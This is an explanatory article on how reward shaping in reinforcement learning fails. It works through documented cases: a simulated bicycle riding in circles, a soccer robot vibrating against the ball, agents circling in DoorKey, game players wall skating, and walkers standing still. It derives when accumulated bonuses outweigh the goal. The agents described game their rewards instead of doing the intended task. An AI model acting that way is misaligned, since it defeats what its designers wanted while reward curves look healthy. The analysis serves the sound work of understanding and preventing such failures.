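# How Shaping Rewards Go Wrong: Bonuses That Outweigh the Goal and Agents That Loop to Collect Them

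## Why designers add shaping rewards, and what counts as failure

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, most tasks have an obvious reward, such as a win at chess or a profit in trading. But that reward may arrive so rarely that the program has almost nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, a technique from animal training in which the designer gives extra rewards for progress toward a good solution (Wiewiora, 2017, *Reward Shaping*). This often works, but it has also produced a simulated bicycle that rode in circles (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*) and a robot soccer player that vibrated against the ball and never tried to score.

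### A robot on a grid

In a simple example, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a floor of 10 by 10 cells, and its goal is in the top-right corner. The program that controls the robot is the *agent*. Each cell is a *state*, and in every state the agent has four *actions*: north, south, east and west. A move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, which at the start of training usually means picking at random. An *episode* is one run, from the starting corner until the robot reaches the goal or time runs out.

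Suppose the designer pays a reward of 1 for arriving and nothing for anything else. This is the *goal reward*, R, the reward that expresses what the designer wants. Training pushes the agent toward a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counted for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.99, a robot that takes the shortest route of 18 moves earns 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84. A robot that wanders for 100 moves before it arrives earns about 0.37, and one that never arrives earns 0. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return, which here is any policy that gets the robot across in 18 moves.

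So R ranks policies in the right order, but the agent can't use it to compare policies until it has reached the goal at least once. The grid has 48,620 shortest routes among about 69 billion possible sequences of 18 moves, so an agent that moves at random has about one chance in 1.4 million of crossing in 18. With no time limit, it will eventually reach the corner, after about 600 moves on average, which is tolerable. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the average rises to about 119,000 moves, though the shortest route takes only 198. If the designer ends each episode after 1,000 moves, the random agent will practically never receive a reward.

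An open floor is also an easy case, because a wrong move sets the robot back only about one cell. In a corridor of 20 steps where one action advances the robot and the other sends it back to the start, random choice needs 20 correct moves in a row to reach the end. That takes about 2.1 million moves on average, and every further step roughly doubles the figure. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) states more generally that an agent whose initial estimates of future reward are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal state at all. Initial estimates are commonly set to zero, which is too low in both of these examples.

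An agent can also fail to learn on a small grid if the reward depends on the path it has taken and not only on the cell it reaches. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) reports such experiments on grids from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 cells, with a reward of 1,000 for the goal. Without shaping, the average return stayed just below zero, so the agent typically did not collect the 1,000. With shaping, it reached far more states, and its performance fell much more slowly as the grid grew. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) still describes very sparse rewards as an open challenge, and warns that even systems that learn their own bonuses may fail on such tasks unless something also drives them to explore.

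### What animal trainers do

Animal trainers faced this problem first. A dog that gets a biscuit only for fetching slippers will probably never get one, because nothing it ordinarily does comes close to the whole task. In *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) breaks the task into stages. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet when it hears the word "slippers". To earn the reward later, the dog must also go near the slippers, then pick them up, and finally bring them.

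The psychologist B. F. Skinner named the method shaping in a 1951 article on how to teach animals. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), a writer for *LOOK* magazine doubted the article's claims, brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes, and asked him to teach her to run up a wall. Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall and rewarded Agnes for lifting her head to one stripe, then only for reaching a higher one. The photographer's flash marked each success, and Agnes then got a cube of beef. She learned to run up the wall in twenty minutes, though Peterson suspects the breed helped, since Dalmatians jump anyway.

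Once Agnes could reach a higher stripe, she no longer got a reward for reaching the lower ones. The trainer watches the animal and withdraws each easy reward once it is no longer needed. If a dog kept getting a biscuit for every visit to the closet, it could collect plenty of biscuits without ever touching a slipper.

In standard reward shaping, the designer adds a *shaping reward* F, also called a *bonus*, to the task's reward function R and trains the agent on the sum R + F. For a robot that has to reach a goal, F might be 0.01 for every move that brings it closer. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) treats the original task as a *Markov decision process*: a set of states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a discount factor and a reward function. Shaping changes only the reward function. The agent learns in the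 altered task, and the designer hopes that the resulting policy will do well in the original one.

The formula for F normally stays the same throughout training. Some designers fade their bonuses out, but the basic method has no equivalent of the trainer who decides there have been enough closet visits and stops rewarding them. Parr says constantly adjusting the rewards may be practical and even satisfying with a pet, but doubts that it is practical or desirable with robots and algorithms. That doubt is reasonable, since training may run for millions of steps with nobody watching. Without such adjustment, the designer has to choose in advance a bonus that will help the agent as a beginner and do no harm once it is competent.

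### Why earlier feedback speeds learning

If the robot reaches the corner by chance after 600 moves, it still has to learn which of them helped. Researchers call this the *temporal credit assignment problem*, and a simple learning algorithm solves it slowly. The first arrival raises only the agent's estimate of the last move's value. Later visits raise the estimate for the move before that, so information about the goal spreads back across the grid roughly one cell at a time.

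Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain shaping in terms of this delay. They measure it by the *reward horizon*, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback about the first. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it exactly. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that a good policy might visit, an action that looks nearly best based on the next H rewards is, with high probability, nearly best over the whole task. With only the goal reward, an agent in the starting corner of the 10 by 10 grid must look 18 moves ahead before any route looks better than another. A suitable bonus for each move toward the goal cuts the horizon to one.

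Laud proved that, for one simple algorithm, learning time depends on the number of states within the horizon, not the size of the whole state space. Laud also tested the idea with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that the proof does not cover, on a 100-by-100 grid where a fifth of all moves went in a random direction. Every move carried the same penalty of 1, which gave the agent no hint about direction, and reaching the goal gave a reward of about 645. Laud divided the grid into bands H moves wide and designed bonuses that gave useful feedback only when the agent crossed from one band into the next, which held the horizon at H or more. Each increase in H from one to ten slowed learning, and at the maximum of 198 the shaped agent learned about as slowly as an agent with no shaping. The learning curves for horizons between 100 and 150 cross, which Laud attributes to the walls of the grid,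 but the overall trend is strong evidence that shaping helps by shortening the wait for useful feedback.

A short horizon makes learning fast, but the agent can still learn the wrong thing, because the definition of the horizon applies to whatever rewards the agent is trained on. If F is large and rewards useless behavior, the agent will get prompt and accurate feedback about how to earn R + F, and will quickly learn that behavior.

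### When shaping has failed

Parr states that a shaping reward should make a task easier to solve without changing its optimal policy. A bonus that doesn't make the task easier wastes the designer's time, but the failures that concern us come from bonuses that change the optimal policy.

The definition needs the two rewards kept apart. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π when one counts the goal reward R and ignores every bonus. Let π′ be the policy that results from training on R + F. Shaping has failed when

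J(π′) < the highest J that any policy could have earned.

Shaping has failed when training on the goal reward R plus the shaping bonus F produces a policy that earns less R than was attainable. Suppose the trained robot takes 100 moves to cross the small grid when 18 would do, so it earns 0.37 in goal reward instead of 0.84. Suppose also that the discounted bonuses come to 0.2 on the direct route and 1.0 on the long one. The total is then 1.04 for the direct route and 1.37 for the long one, so the long route is better under the reward the agent was trained on. A designer who plots only the total will see a healthy learning curve, and needs a separate plot of R to see the failure.

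The benchmark is what the agent could have earned, not what it would have earned without shaping. On the large grid, an unshaped agent may earn no task reward because it never finds the goal, while a shaped agent may earn none because it gets more total reward by doing something else. Comparing the two would show no harm. By this strict benchmark, a shaped agent that reaches the goal by a poor route has failed even if an unshaped agent would never reach it, though a designer might reasonably accept the poor route.

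Almost every trained agent falls a little short of the best possible policy, so a gap in R does not by itself show that the bonus is at fault. The agent may need more training. Wiewiora describes a clear case of failure caused by shaping, in which the learner settles on a policy that is optimal with the shaping rewards but suboptimal for the original task. More training cannot fix that, and a better learning algorithm will, if anything, find the wrong policy sooner.

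In a shaping failure, the code computes exactly the bonus that the designer wrote down, and the learning algorithm works as it should. The mistake is the designer's belief that a policy that does well on R + F will also do well on R, so a line-by-line check of the program would not find it. People often call these cases bugs, which is misleading. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) puts the word in quotation marks and traces some well-known examples to the mathematical form of the added rewards. A programming error is a mismatch between the code and what the programmer meant to write, such as a flipped sign that rewards the robot for moving away from the goal, and correcting the sign fixes the problem.

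Shaping failures also differ from cases in which an agent alters its own reward signal. A robot with access to the computer that calculates its reward might overwrite the stored number, or it might cover the sensor that reports its position, so that its reward no longer matches what it did. The robot that takes the long way round earned every bonus under the designer's own rules, for moves it actually made. Securing the reward computer against interference would not change its behavior.

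## The bicycle and soccer cases as reported and as retold

The bicycle and the soccer player are the standard examples of shaping gone wrong. The bicycle agent's designers reported that they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away again. People often retell both cases as small bonuses adding up until they outweigh the goal, which fits the soccer player reasonably well but isn't the mistake the bicycle agent's designers described.

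### The simulated bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm's agent had to learn first to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then to ride it to a particular place. The second task is hard because the agent has to keep its balance while leaning to turn toward the goal. The agent learned as it rode, using Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates the future reward for each action in each state. After every step, the algorithm compares its estimate with what happened, then corrects the estimate for the last action and, to a lesser degree, the estimates for the actions shortly before it.

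Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* uses the same bicycle again and gives the settings for the balancing task. At each time step the agent receives five numbers: the angle of the handlebars, how fast that angle is changing, and the bicycle's angle from the vertical with its speed and acceleration. The agent then chooses how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift its weight sideways, with three options for each and so nine possible actions. To solve the task it must stay up for 1,000 seconds, long enough to ride 2.8 km. The reward is −1 for falling and 0 at every other step, so the agent's only reason to stay upright is to avoid the penalty.

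Lagoudakis and Parr, in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (2003), applied a different algorithm to the same bicycle model. In their version, the goal is 1 km from the start, and the bicycle sets off at right angles to it. At about 2.8 meters per second, the ride takes six minutes, or about 36,000 steps of a hundredth of a second each. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Randløv used for balancing, a reward of 1 that far in the future is worth less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰ at the start. At that discount factor, the agent needs some earlier reward, because a reward for arriving would give it practically no reason to turn toward the goal, even if it already knew the way.

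### Circles around the starting point

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021), in *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, quote Randløv and Alstrøm's account of what went wrong. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm explained, "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

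At 2.8 meters per second, one lap of such a circle takes between 45 seconds and two minutes. The bicycle gets 40 to 100 meters closer to a distant goal during half of the lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. The agent collected a bonus while approaching the goal, received no penalty while moving away, and could then collect the bonus again. A bicycle that rode straight to the goal would earn the bonus for each meter only once.

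Randløv and Alstrøm did go on to solve the combined task. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues describe Randløv and Alstrøm's approach as a hierarchy of reward signals, an attempt to keep the extra rewards separate from the basic task. A more direct repair is to penalize retreat at the same rate as progress is rewarded, as Lagoudakis and Parr did. Their bonus was 1% of the net change in the distance to the goal, in meters, so ten meters of progress added 0.1 to the reward and ten meters of retreat subtracted 0.1. Apart from the effect of discounting, a full circle earned no net bonus.

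Lagoudakis and Parr trained their agent on short bursts of random riding. They cut each burst off after 20 steps, a fifth of a second, because a bicycle under random control soon enters a "death spiral" from which it can't recover. It travels only about half a meter in that time, so it never came near the goal during training. After 5,000 bursts, the resulting policies still reached the goal about 95% of the time, and the successful ones usually rode little more than the necessary kilometer. A bonus for net progress can evidently guide a bicycle to a goal it never reached in training. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of switching to this bonus, because Lagoudakis and Parr also used a different learning algorithm and discount factor, added a second shaping reward based on changes in the bicycle's tilt, and had no run with the one-sided bonus for comparison.

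Q-learning did much worse on the same task and never got the bicycle to the goal. A version that went over its stored experience 100 times sometimes kept the bicycle upright for a full 12-minute episode, but it never reached the goal. The net-progress bonus no longer rewarded circling, and Lagoudakis and Parr attributed the poor results to how the algorithm represented its estimates and to its sensitivity to the learning rate. A bicycle that keeps riding without reaching the goal is therefore weak evidence about what went wrong, and diagnosing the failure requires knowing exactly what the designers rewarded.

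### How the story changed

In the 2024 lecture, two decades after training the bicycle with Lagoudakis, Parr describes a different bonus, a reward for balancing. The bicycle earns it for as long as it stays up, so the total may outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. If turning toward the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles. Parr presents this as a possibility and does not tie it to a particular experiment.

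The two versions differ in whether the bicycle needs to circle to earn its reward. If the reward is for balancing, circling is just a safe way to stay upright, and riding in a straight line earns exactly as much. A bicycle rewarded for approaching the goal earns nothing by riding straight away from it. It has to keep coming back, because it can earn the bonus again only by regaining distance it has lost.

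The two versions of the bicycle problem also need different fixes. Parr suggests adjusting the relative sizes of the balancing reward and the goal reward, which is tricky in practice. The original bicycle needed a penalty for riding away from the goal. Halving its bonus would only have halved the reward for each lap, and the goal would still have been too far away for its reward to outweigh that.

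The lecture's version is doubtful as history. In Randløv's later paper, the balancing reward is a penalty for falling, with nothing for each second upright. If the riding experiments used the same scheme, there was no balancing bonus to accumulate. The penalty may still have contributed to the circling, since losing a point for each fall favors steady turns over risky ones. That would explain why the bicycle settled on a smooth circle rather than a zigzag. But the reward the agent accumulated by circling was the one for progress.

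Another version appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of cases in which an AI system met its objective as written but not as intended. The bicycle entry describes the mechanism correctly, including the missing punishment for moving away, but says the agent circled "around the goal" when it actually circled around the starting point. The difference matters because a bicycle on a circle centered on the goal stays at the same distance from it, so it would earn no reward for getting closer. An off-center loop near the goal could earn reward, but a bicycle that close could also simply ride to the goal. The original agent stayed within about 50 meters of where it began, which in a task of Lagoudakis and Parr's size would leave at least 950 meters to go.

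The list credits the entry to the writer Gwern Branwen, who kept an earlier collection, so the story had already been retold at least once. This is normal for such lists. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) said it had gathered around 60 examples by combining existing lists with contributions from other researchers. Such compilations are useful for finding cases, but a one-sentence summary can easily lose the detail that explains the failure.

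Accounts that stay close to the original wording are more reliable. Toryn Klassen's 2016 slide presentation quotes the same passage as Behboudian and colleagues and uses a small ring of states to show how a bonus for moving in the right direction can make circling earn more reward than reaching the goal. Harutyunyan and colleagues write that the agent got "distracted" and learned to ride in a loop that gave it reward forever. They also tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid, which they call a minimal working example of the bicycle problem.

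Their agent started in the top-left corner and had to reach the bottom-right one within 10,000 steps. It received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down and nothing for moves left or up. Across 50 runs of 100 episodes each, its performance got worse with practice as it learned to collect the bonus instead of reaching the goal. The grid has no balancing reward and nothing to fall off, so a badly designed progress bonus is enough to cause the failure. The match with the bicycle is not exact, however, because if a move into a wall leaves the agent in place, as is usual in such grids, it could also earn the bonus without retreating, by pushing against the right-hand wall.

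### The soccer player

Much less detail survives about the soccer player. In Parr's account, the designer adds a reward for getting the ball, and the robot "vibrates", touching the ball continually, because the accumulated reward for touching exceeds the reward for a goal. *Specification Gaming Examples* has nearly the same story in one sentence, in which the robot learned to get to the ball and touch it as fast as possible.

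The list gives the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell as its source for the soccer case, but that paper is mainly theoretical. Neither Parr nor the list specifies the size of the bonus, the learning algorithm, the number of training runs, how anyone fixed the problem, or whether the robot was real or simulated. The case is best treated as an anecdote. It shows how a reward for touching the ball can go wrong, but not how often this happens or how large the bonus has to be.

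The vibration is a clue to how the reward was defined. If the designers had rewarded every moment of contact with the ball, the robot would have earned the most by standing still against it. If they rewarded each new touch, the robot had to break contact before it could earn again, and the fastest way to do that would look like vibration. The second reading fits the reported behavior better, though the word "vibrates" is weak evidence for the exact form of the reward function.

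On that reading, the soccer player shows both mechanisms. It loses nothing by moving away from the ball and is rewarded for coming back, like the bicycle on its circle, and these small rewards add up to more than the reward for a goal, like the balancing rewards in Parr's version. Parr stresses this accumulation when describing the two failures, but proposes a remedy for the loops, which is to ensure that an agent never gains shaping reward by completing a cycle. This rule also applies to rewards for balancing, since a bicycle can return to an earlier position and posture after earning a bonus at every step.

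### Recent robots with similar rewards

The danger in Parr's story is real even if no bicycle ever behaved that way. A fixed bonus for every second upright will eventually add up to more than any fixed reward for arriving, unless discounting or a time limit caps the total first. Designers still have to deal with this. The robot in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) gets a reward at every step for staying within the boundaries of the trail, much as Parr's bicycle gets one for staying upright. If that reward stopped on arrival, the robot could collect more by arriving later. Its designers avoid this by fixing the length of each episode and making the reward per step for standing still in the target zone higher than any the robot can get while driving, so arriving sooner gives it more steps at the higher rate.

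*Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) describes a robot that learns to dribble a ball into a goal. The robot earns rewards for reducing its distance to the ball, for reducing the ball's distance to the goal and for facing the ball, plus 10 for a goal. It also receives a small penalty at every step. It gets no bonus for touching the ball. Vibrating against a ball that stays put would reduce neither distance, so the robot would earn no reward for progress.

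The designers made one exception to the distance rule. The robot normally loses reward when it gets farther from the ball, but not when the gap widens because it knocked the ball toward the goal, which is what the designers wanted. This lets the gap grow a little without penalty, and the robot can then earn reward for closing it, but the exception applies only while the ball is moving toward the goal. The designers also count physical goals separately from the training reward, because the system's estimate of the ball's position sometimes registers a goal that never happened.

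## How small bonuses add up to more than the goal

Parr's version of the bicycle story is an example of *accumulation*, where many small bonuses add up to more than the goal reward, so the agent gets more reward by postponing the goal. A designer can work out in advance when this will happen from the sizes of the two rewards, the discount factor and the time limit.

### When stalling beats finishing

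Suppose an agent earns a bonus b at every step until it reaches the goal. It then receives the goal reward G, and the episode ends. If it collects T bonuses on the way, its return is

b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b + γᵀG.

An agent that never finishes keeps collecting the bonus, and its return is

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ).

The two agents earn the same for the first T steps. After that, one receives G and the other has an endless stream of bonuses, worth b/(1 − γ) at that moment. Discounting shrinks both by the same factor, γᵀ, so never finishing beats finishing exactly when

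b/(1 − γ) > G.

The distance to the goal has dropped out, so moving the goal closer to the start would not help.

If the goal reward is 100 and the bonus is 0.5 per step, collecting the bonus forever is worth 50 at γ = 0.99, so the agent does better to finish. Raising γ to 0.999 increases that value to 500 without changing either reward, and the agent now does better to stall. This is a problem for designers because a distant goal, like the one in the bicycle task, is a good reason to raise γ.

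Comparing the bonus with what an agent one step from the goal loses by waiting gives the same threshold. Waiting one step multiplies the goal reward by γ, a loss of (1 − γ)G. The loss is 1 point at γ = 0.99, which is more than the bonus of 0.5, but only 0.1 at γ = 0.999. If waiting one step increases the agent's return, so does waiting another, because the agent faces the same choice at the next step.

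Without discounting, an endless stream of bonuses outweighs any goal reward, however small the bonus. A limit of H steps caps the total. Stalling then earns bH and finishing earns bT + G, so stalling wins when

b(H − T) > G.

With the same two rewards, an agent earns more by stalling than by finishing if finishing would give up more than 200 steps of bonuses. An agent closer to the goal gives up more bonuses by finishing, so it has more reason to stall.

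An undiscounted agent that can see how much time is left can do even better by collecting bonuses until the last moment and then finishing. Any positive bonus makes this worthwhile. The agent still earns the full goal reward if that reward doesn't depend on when it finishes, but an agent that can't see how much time is left, or heads for the goal too late, will lose all of it.

With both discounting and a time limit, stalling beats finishing when b(1 − γᴴ⁻ᵀ)/(1 − γ) > G. In the example with γ = 0.999, this happens once finishing would give up 224 or more steps of bonuses. But the limit caps the bonuses only if the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as the end. Many algorithms distinguish *termination*, when something in the task ends the episode, from *truncation*, when time runs out. At a truncation, they add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. *Artificial Intelligence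 for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes the runner-up in a 2018 contest to control a simulated walker doing this. An agent trained this way learns as if the bonuses went on forever, so a short time limit does not prevent stalling.

### A risk on the way to the goal

The risk of falling during a turn, which Parr includes in the bicycle story, lowers the threshold. Suppose first that the last move before the goal fails with probability p, and that a failure ends the episode with no further reward. The goal is then worth only (1 − p)G on average, and stalling wins when

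b/(1 − γ) > (1 − p)G.

With a goal reward G = 100, a per-step bonus b = 0.5 and a discount factor γ = 0.99, the agent should stall if the last move fails more than half the time.

The bicycle's risk comes earlier, when it turns, and a fall at that point also costs it the bonuses it would have earned on the way. Write V for b/(1 − γ), the value of riding in circles forever, and suppose that circling is perfectly safe. If the goal is T steps away after the turn, turning is worth

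(1 − p)[(1 − γᵀ)V + γᵀG].

Circling wins when V is larger than this, which rearranges to

V > G × q/(p + q), where q = (1 − p)γᵀ.

When there is no risk, p is zero and the condition is the original one, but any risk makes distance matter again, because q shrinks as the goal gets farther away. The bonus of 0.5 was safe at γ = 0.99, but a one-in-ten chance of falling during the turn makes it unsafe once the goal is 219 or more steps away. The bicycle ride in Lagoudakis and Parr's experiment took about 36,000 steps.

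The risk is highest early in training. A bonus that would be harmless to a skilled rider may teach an unskilled one to circle, and one that only circles gets little practice at turning.

### Why agents hover near the goal

Accumulated bonuses give the agent a reason to avoid the goal only if reaching it ends the episode. If the agent could receive G and go on collecting b at every step, it would earn more by reaching the goal, because it would get G in addition to the same bonuses.

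Ending the episode at the goal does the most obvious harm when the bonus rewards being close to the goal. Suppose the robot on the 10 by 10 grid, whose goal reward is 1, also earns 0.01 × (18 − d) at each step, where d is its distance from the goal in moves. The bonus rises with every move toward the goal's corner. In the cell just west of the goal, the robot can push north against the wall to stay in place and earn 0.17 per step. At γ = 0.99, staying there forever is worth 17, far more than the goal reward, so the robot does better by stopping next to the goal than by entering it.

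If the designer instead subtracts 0.01 × d from the reward at each step, each move toward the goal still earns 0.01 more than standing still. But the robot now loses reward at every step it spends outside the goal, so it has an incentive to go in. The two rules differ by a constant 0.18 per step. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the best policy when all episodes have the same length, but it can when the agent can choose how long an episode lasts.

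*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two reward rules that avoid the problem. In the first, which resembles the trail-racing robot's reward, each episode lasts a fixed 1,000 steps. The agent gets 1 for every step inside the target and a penalty equal to its distance from the target for every step outside, so hovering just outside gives a slightly negative reward. In the second, the agent gets −1 for every step and the episode ends when it reaches the target, so the best policy is to get there as soon as possible.

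### Walking in circles in DoorKey

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write shaping rewards for MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles. In the DoorKey-8×8 puzzle, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a square on the other side. One of the generated rewards included a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting the bonus, and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*.

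Checking the inequality requires the size of the goal reward, which depends on how many steps the agent takes. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the puzzle, *Door Key*, gives the reward as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for success and 0 for failure. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the limit for the 8×8 version as 640 steps and calculates that a direct route of 18 steps earns 0.9747. That limit is ten times the number of cells, as is the 360-step limit that *StructRL* (2026) uses for the 6×6 version.

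Wang and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99. If they kept the standard limit, an agent that could step forward at every step would earn 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, about twice the goal reward. But circling requires turns, which use up steps without earning a bonus. The tightest circle has one turn for each step forward, which halves the value to about 1.0, roughly equal to the goal reward. A longer loop with three steps forward for each turn is worth about 1.5, so the agent would earn more by circling that loop than by finishing.

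The other details change little. Delay lowers the goal reward by only 0.0014 a step, and at this discount factor the bonuses after step 600 add less than 1% to the total. Circling would look even better on a plot of undiscounted reward, where an agent on the longer loop would collect about 9.6 in a full episode and one that went straight to the goal would get a little more than 1.

The inequality holds, but it may not be the whole explanation. Without shaping, the agent solved the puzzle in only 2.3% of episodes. An agent that rarely reaches the goal can't learn that the goal is worth less than circling, and it might keep collecting the bonus even if the goal were worth far more. The puzzle was learnable, since the agent solved it in 100% of episodes with hand-written bonuses. A run with a bonus of 0.005 for each step forward would help separate the two explanations, because circling could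 then earn at most 0.5. If the agent still circled, accumulated bonuses would not be the reason.

Another reward function for the same puzzle included a bonus of 0.01 per step for holding the key. At γ = 0.99, holding it forever would be worth 1.0, again about the same as the goal. The function also subtracted 0.02 per step after 80% of the time had passed, but that is 512 steps into the episode, and discounting shrinks a penalty that far ahead to about 0.6% of its size. The agent solved 29% of episodes in a short trial. The language model then removed the bonus for holding the key and added one for making new progress across the grid, and success rose to 67%. Because it made both changes at once, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing the key bonus.

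Wang and colleagues also built an automatic check for flooding. It raises a warning when the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeed. A success earns at most 1, so the goal then contributes less than 0.2 to the average, and bonuses must supply the rest. The check is sensible but crude, because it can also flag an agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door and is about to discover the goal. In a test with three runs per puzzle, turning the check off left success on DoorKey-8×8 about the same and raised it on a harder puzzle from 71% to 100%. Three runs are too few to trust the size of that gain, but Wang and colleagues also suspect that the check raises false alarms.

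### Wall skating in Roller Champions

A small bonus can make an agent that has learned to score forget how. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes training computer players for a team sport on skates, in which a team has to carry the ball past a series of checkpoints before it can shoot. The players received a reward of 2 for each point their team scored and smaller rewards for the checkpoints. The developers also wanted them to skate on the arena walls, so they gave the player with the ball a bonus that rose with its height on the wall, to a maximum of 0.003. The players maximized this bonus and stopped playing the game. A bonus for passing the ball also made them unlearn scoring.

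It takes 667 of the largest wall bonuses to match a single point. Whether a player could collect enough of them depends on the discount factor, γ, and how often the game paid the bonus, neither of which Iskander and colleagues report. The players chose an action once every 15 updates of the game's physics. If the game paid the bonus once per decision, wall skating would outweigh a point only with γ above 0.9985. If it paid the bonus at every update, the total would be about 0.0225 per decision, and wall skating would outweigh a point with any γ above 0.9775. That range includes the common setting of 0.99, so accumulation is a plausible explanation but not an established one.

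A point was also worth less than 2 to a player that might lose the ball on the way to the goal. This is the risk p from the bicycle example, with an opponent's tackle instead of a fall. And scoring prevented any further bonuses because it ended the training episode, which normally lasted about 15 seconds once the players had learned to score. Iskander and colleagues attributed the failure to the wall bonus being more immediate.

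The bonus was unnecessary. When the developers rewarded only checkpoints and points, the players learned to pass and to avoid opponents by skating on the walls.

### Standing still in the prosthetics challenge

In the contest that Kidziński and colleagues organized, competitors built controllers to make a simulated person with a prosthetic leg walk at a requested speed and direction. In the final round, the reward at each step was 10 minus the square of the error in velocity, minus a small penalty for muscle effort. An episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, or ten seconds, but ended early if the person fell. The 10 points were part of the official score, not a shaping reward that a competitor had added, but they still acted as a bonus for staying upright. Several competitors found that their agents learned to stand still.

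The requested speed started at 1.25 meters per second. Standing still therefore gave a squared error of about 1.56 and earned 8.44 a step, compared with 10 for walking perfectly. A thousand steps of standing earned about 8,440, and a perfect walker had to stay up for 844 steps to match that. In the first round, the reward had been 9 minus the squared error and the requested speed had been 3 meters per second, so standing still had earned nothing.

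Under the final-round reward, a walker that never falls earns up to 10,000, which is more than an agent can earn by standing still. In DoorKey, by contrast, the bonus for circling could outweigh the goal even for an agent that had mastered the puzzle. The agents that stood still had not yet learned the better policy. One competitor, Lance Rane, started each training episode from a random point in recordings of human walking, and Rane's agents learned to walk. Without this technique, but with the same reward, they scored fairly well by staying still.

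Other competitors changed the reward. Mattias Ljungström multiplied the penalty for the velocity error by 8 and capped it at 12. Aditya Bhatt replaced the subtraction with a division, making the reward 10/(1 + squared error). Jeremy Watson cut the base reward from 10 to 2. The table shows the reward under each rule at 1.25 meters per second, leaving out the penalty for muscle effort and any other penalties the competitors added.

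| Reward rule | Standing still, per step | Perfect walking, per step | Steps of walking needed to match 1,000 of standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 8.44 | 10 | 844 |
| Bhatt | 3.90 | 10 | 391 |
| Watson | 0.44 | 2 | 219 |
| Ljungström | −2 | 10 | 1 |

Watson meant the smaller base to make the agent lose reward for standing still. By this arithmetic, it would do so only when the requested speed was above 1.41 meters per second. The change could have helped anyway, because a beginner needs to stay on its feet for far less time before walking earns more than standing. Discounting also shortens that time. At γ = 0.98, which Bhatt used, even the official reward favors perfect walking over standing if the walker stays up for 92 steps, a little under a second. That may still be a long time for a beginner.

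### Penalties and early endings

Ljungström's rule deducts 2 points for every step an agent stands still, which also creates an incentive to fall over. An agent that stands for the whole episode loses 2,000 points, while one that falls over at once loses very little. Ljungström's agents learned to walk anyway, and the entry came fourth, but in other tasks agents do end the episode early to avoid penalties.

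Suppose every step costs c, the goal is T steps away, and the agent can end the episode in K steps by failing, at an extra cost of L. Without discounting, finishing earns G − cT and failing earns −cK − L, so failing on purpose wins when

c(T − K) > G + L.

If the robot's 10 by 10 grid has a pit two steps from the start, with no extra penalty for falling in, a penalty on each step can make the pit a better choice than the goal. At 0.1 per step, the total reward is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 for the 18-step trip to the goal and −0.2 for jumping into the pit. At 0.05 per step, the goal is better, with 0.1 against −0.1. Even then, a robot that has not yet found the goal may choose the pit, because it has learned only that longer episodes bring larger total penalties.

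*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compared bonuses and penalties on the same puzzles. Its agents learned by imitating an expert. A second program, the discriminator, estimated the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent earned more for moves it rated more likely to be the expert's. One standard formula for this reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, while another, log D, is always negative.

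With the positive reward, the agents tended not to finish, because finishing would have ended the rewards. In an idealized version of the problem, Jena and colleagues show that an agent can follow the expert to the last step and then alternate between wrong and right moves forever. This earns more than finishing if γ is above about 0.618. The threshold is low because the last move earns no more than any other right move, so the bonuses don't have to exceed a large reward for finishing.

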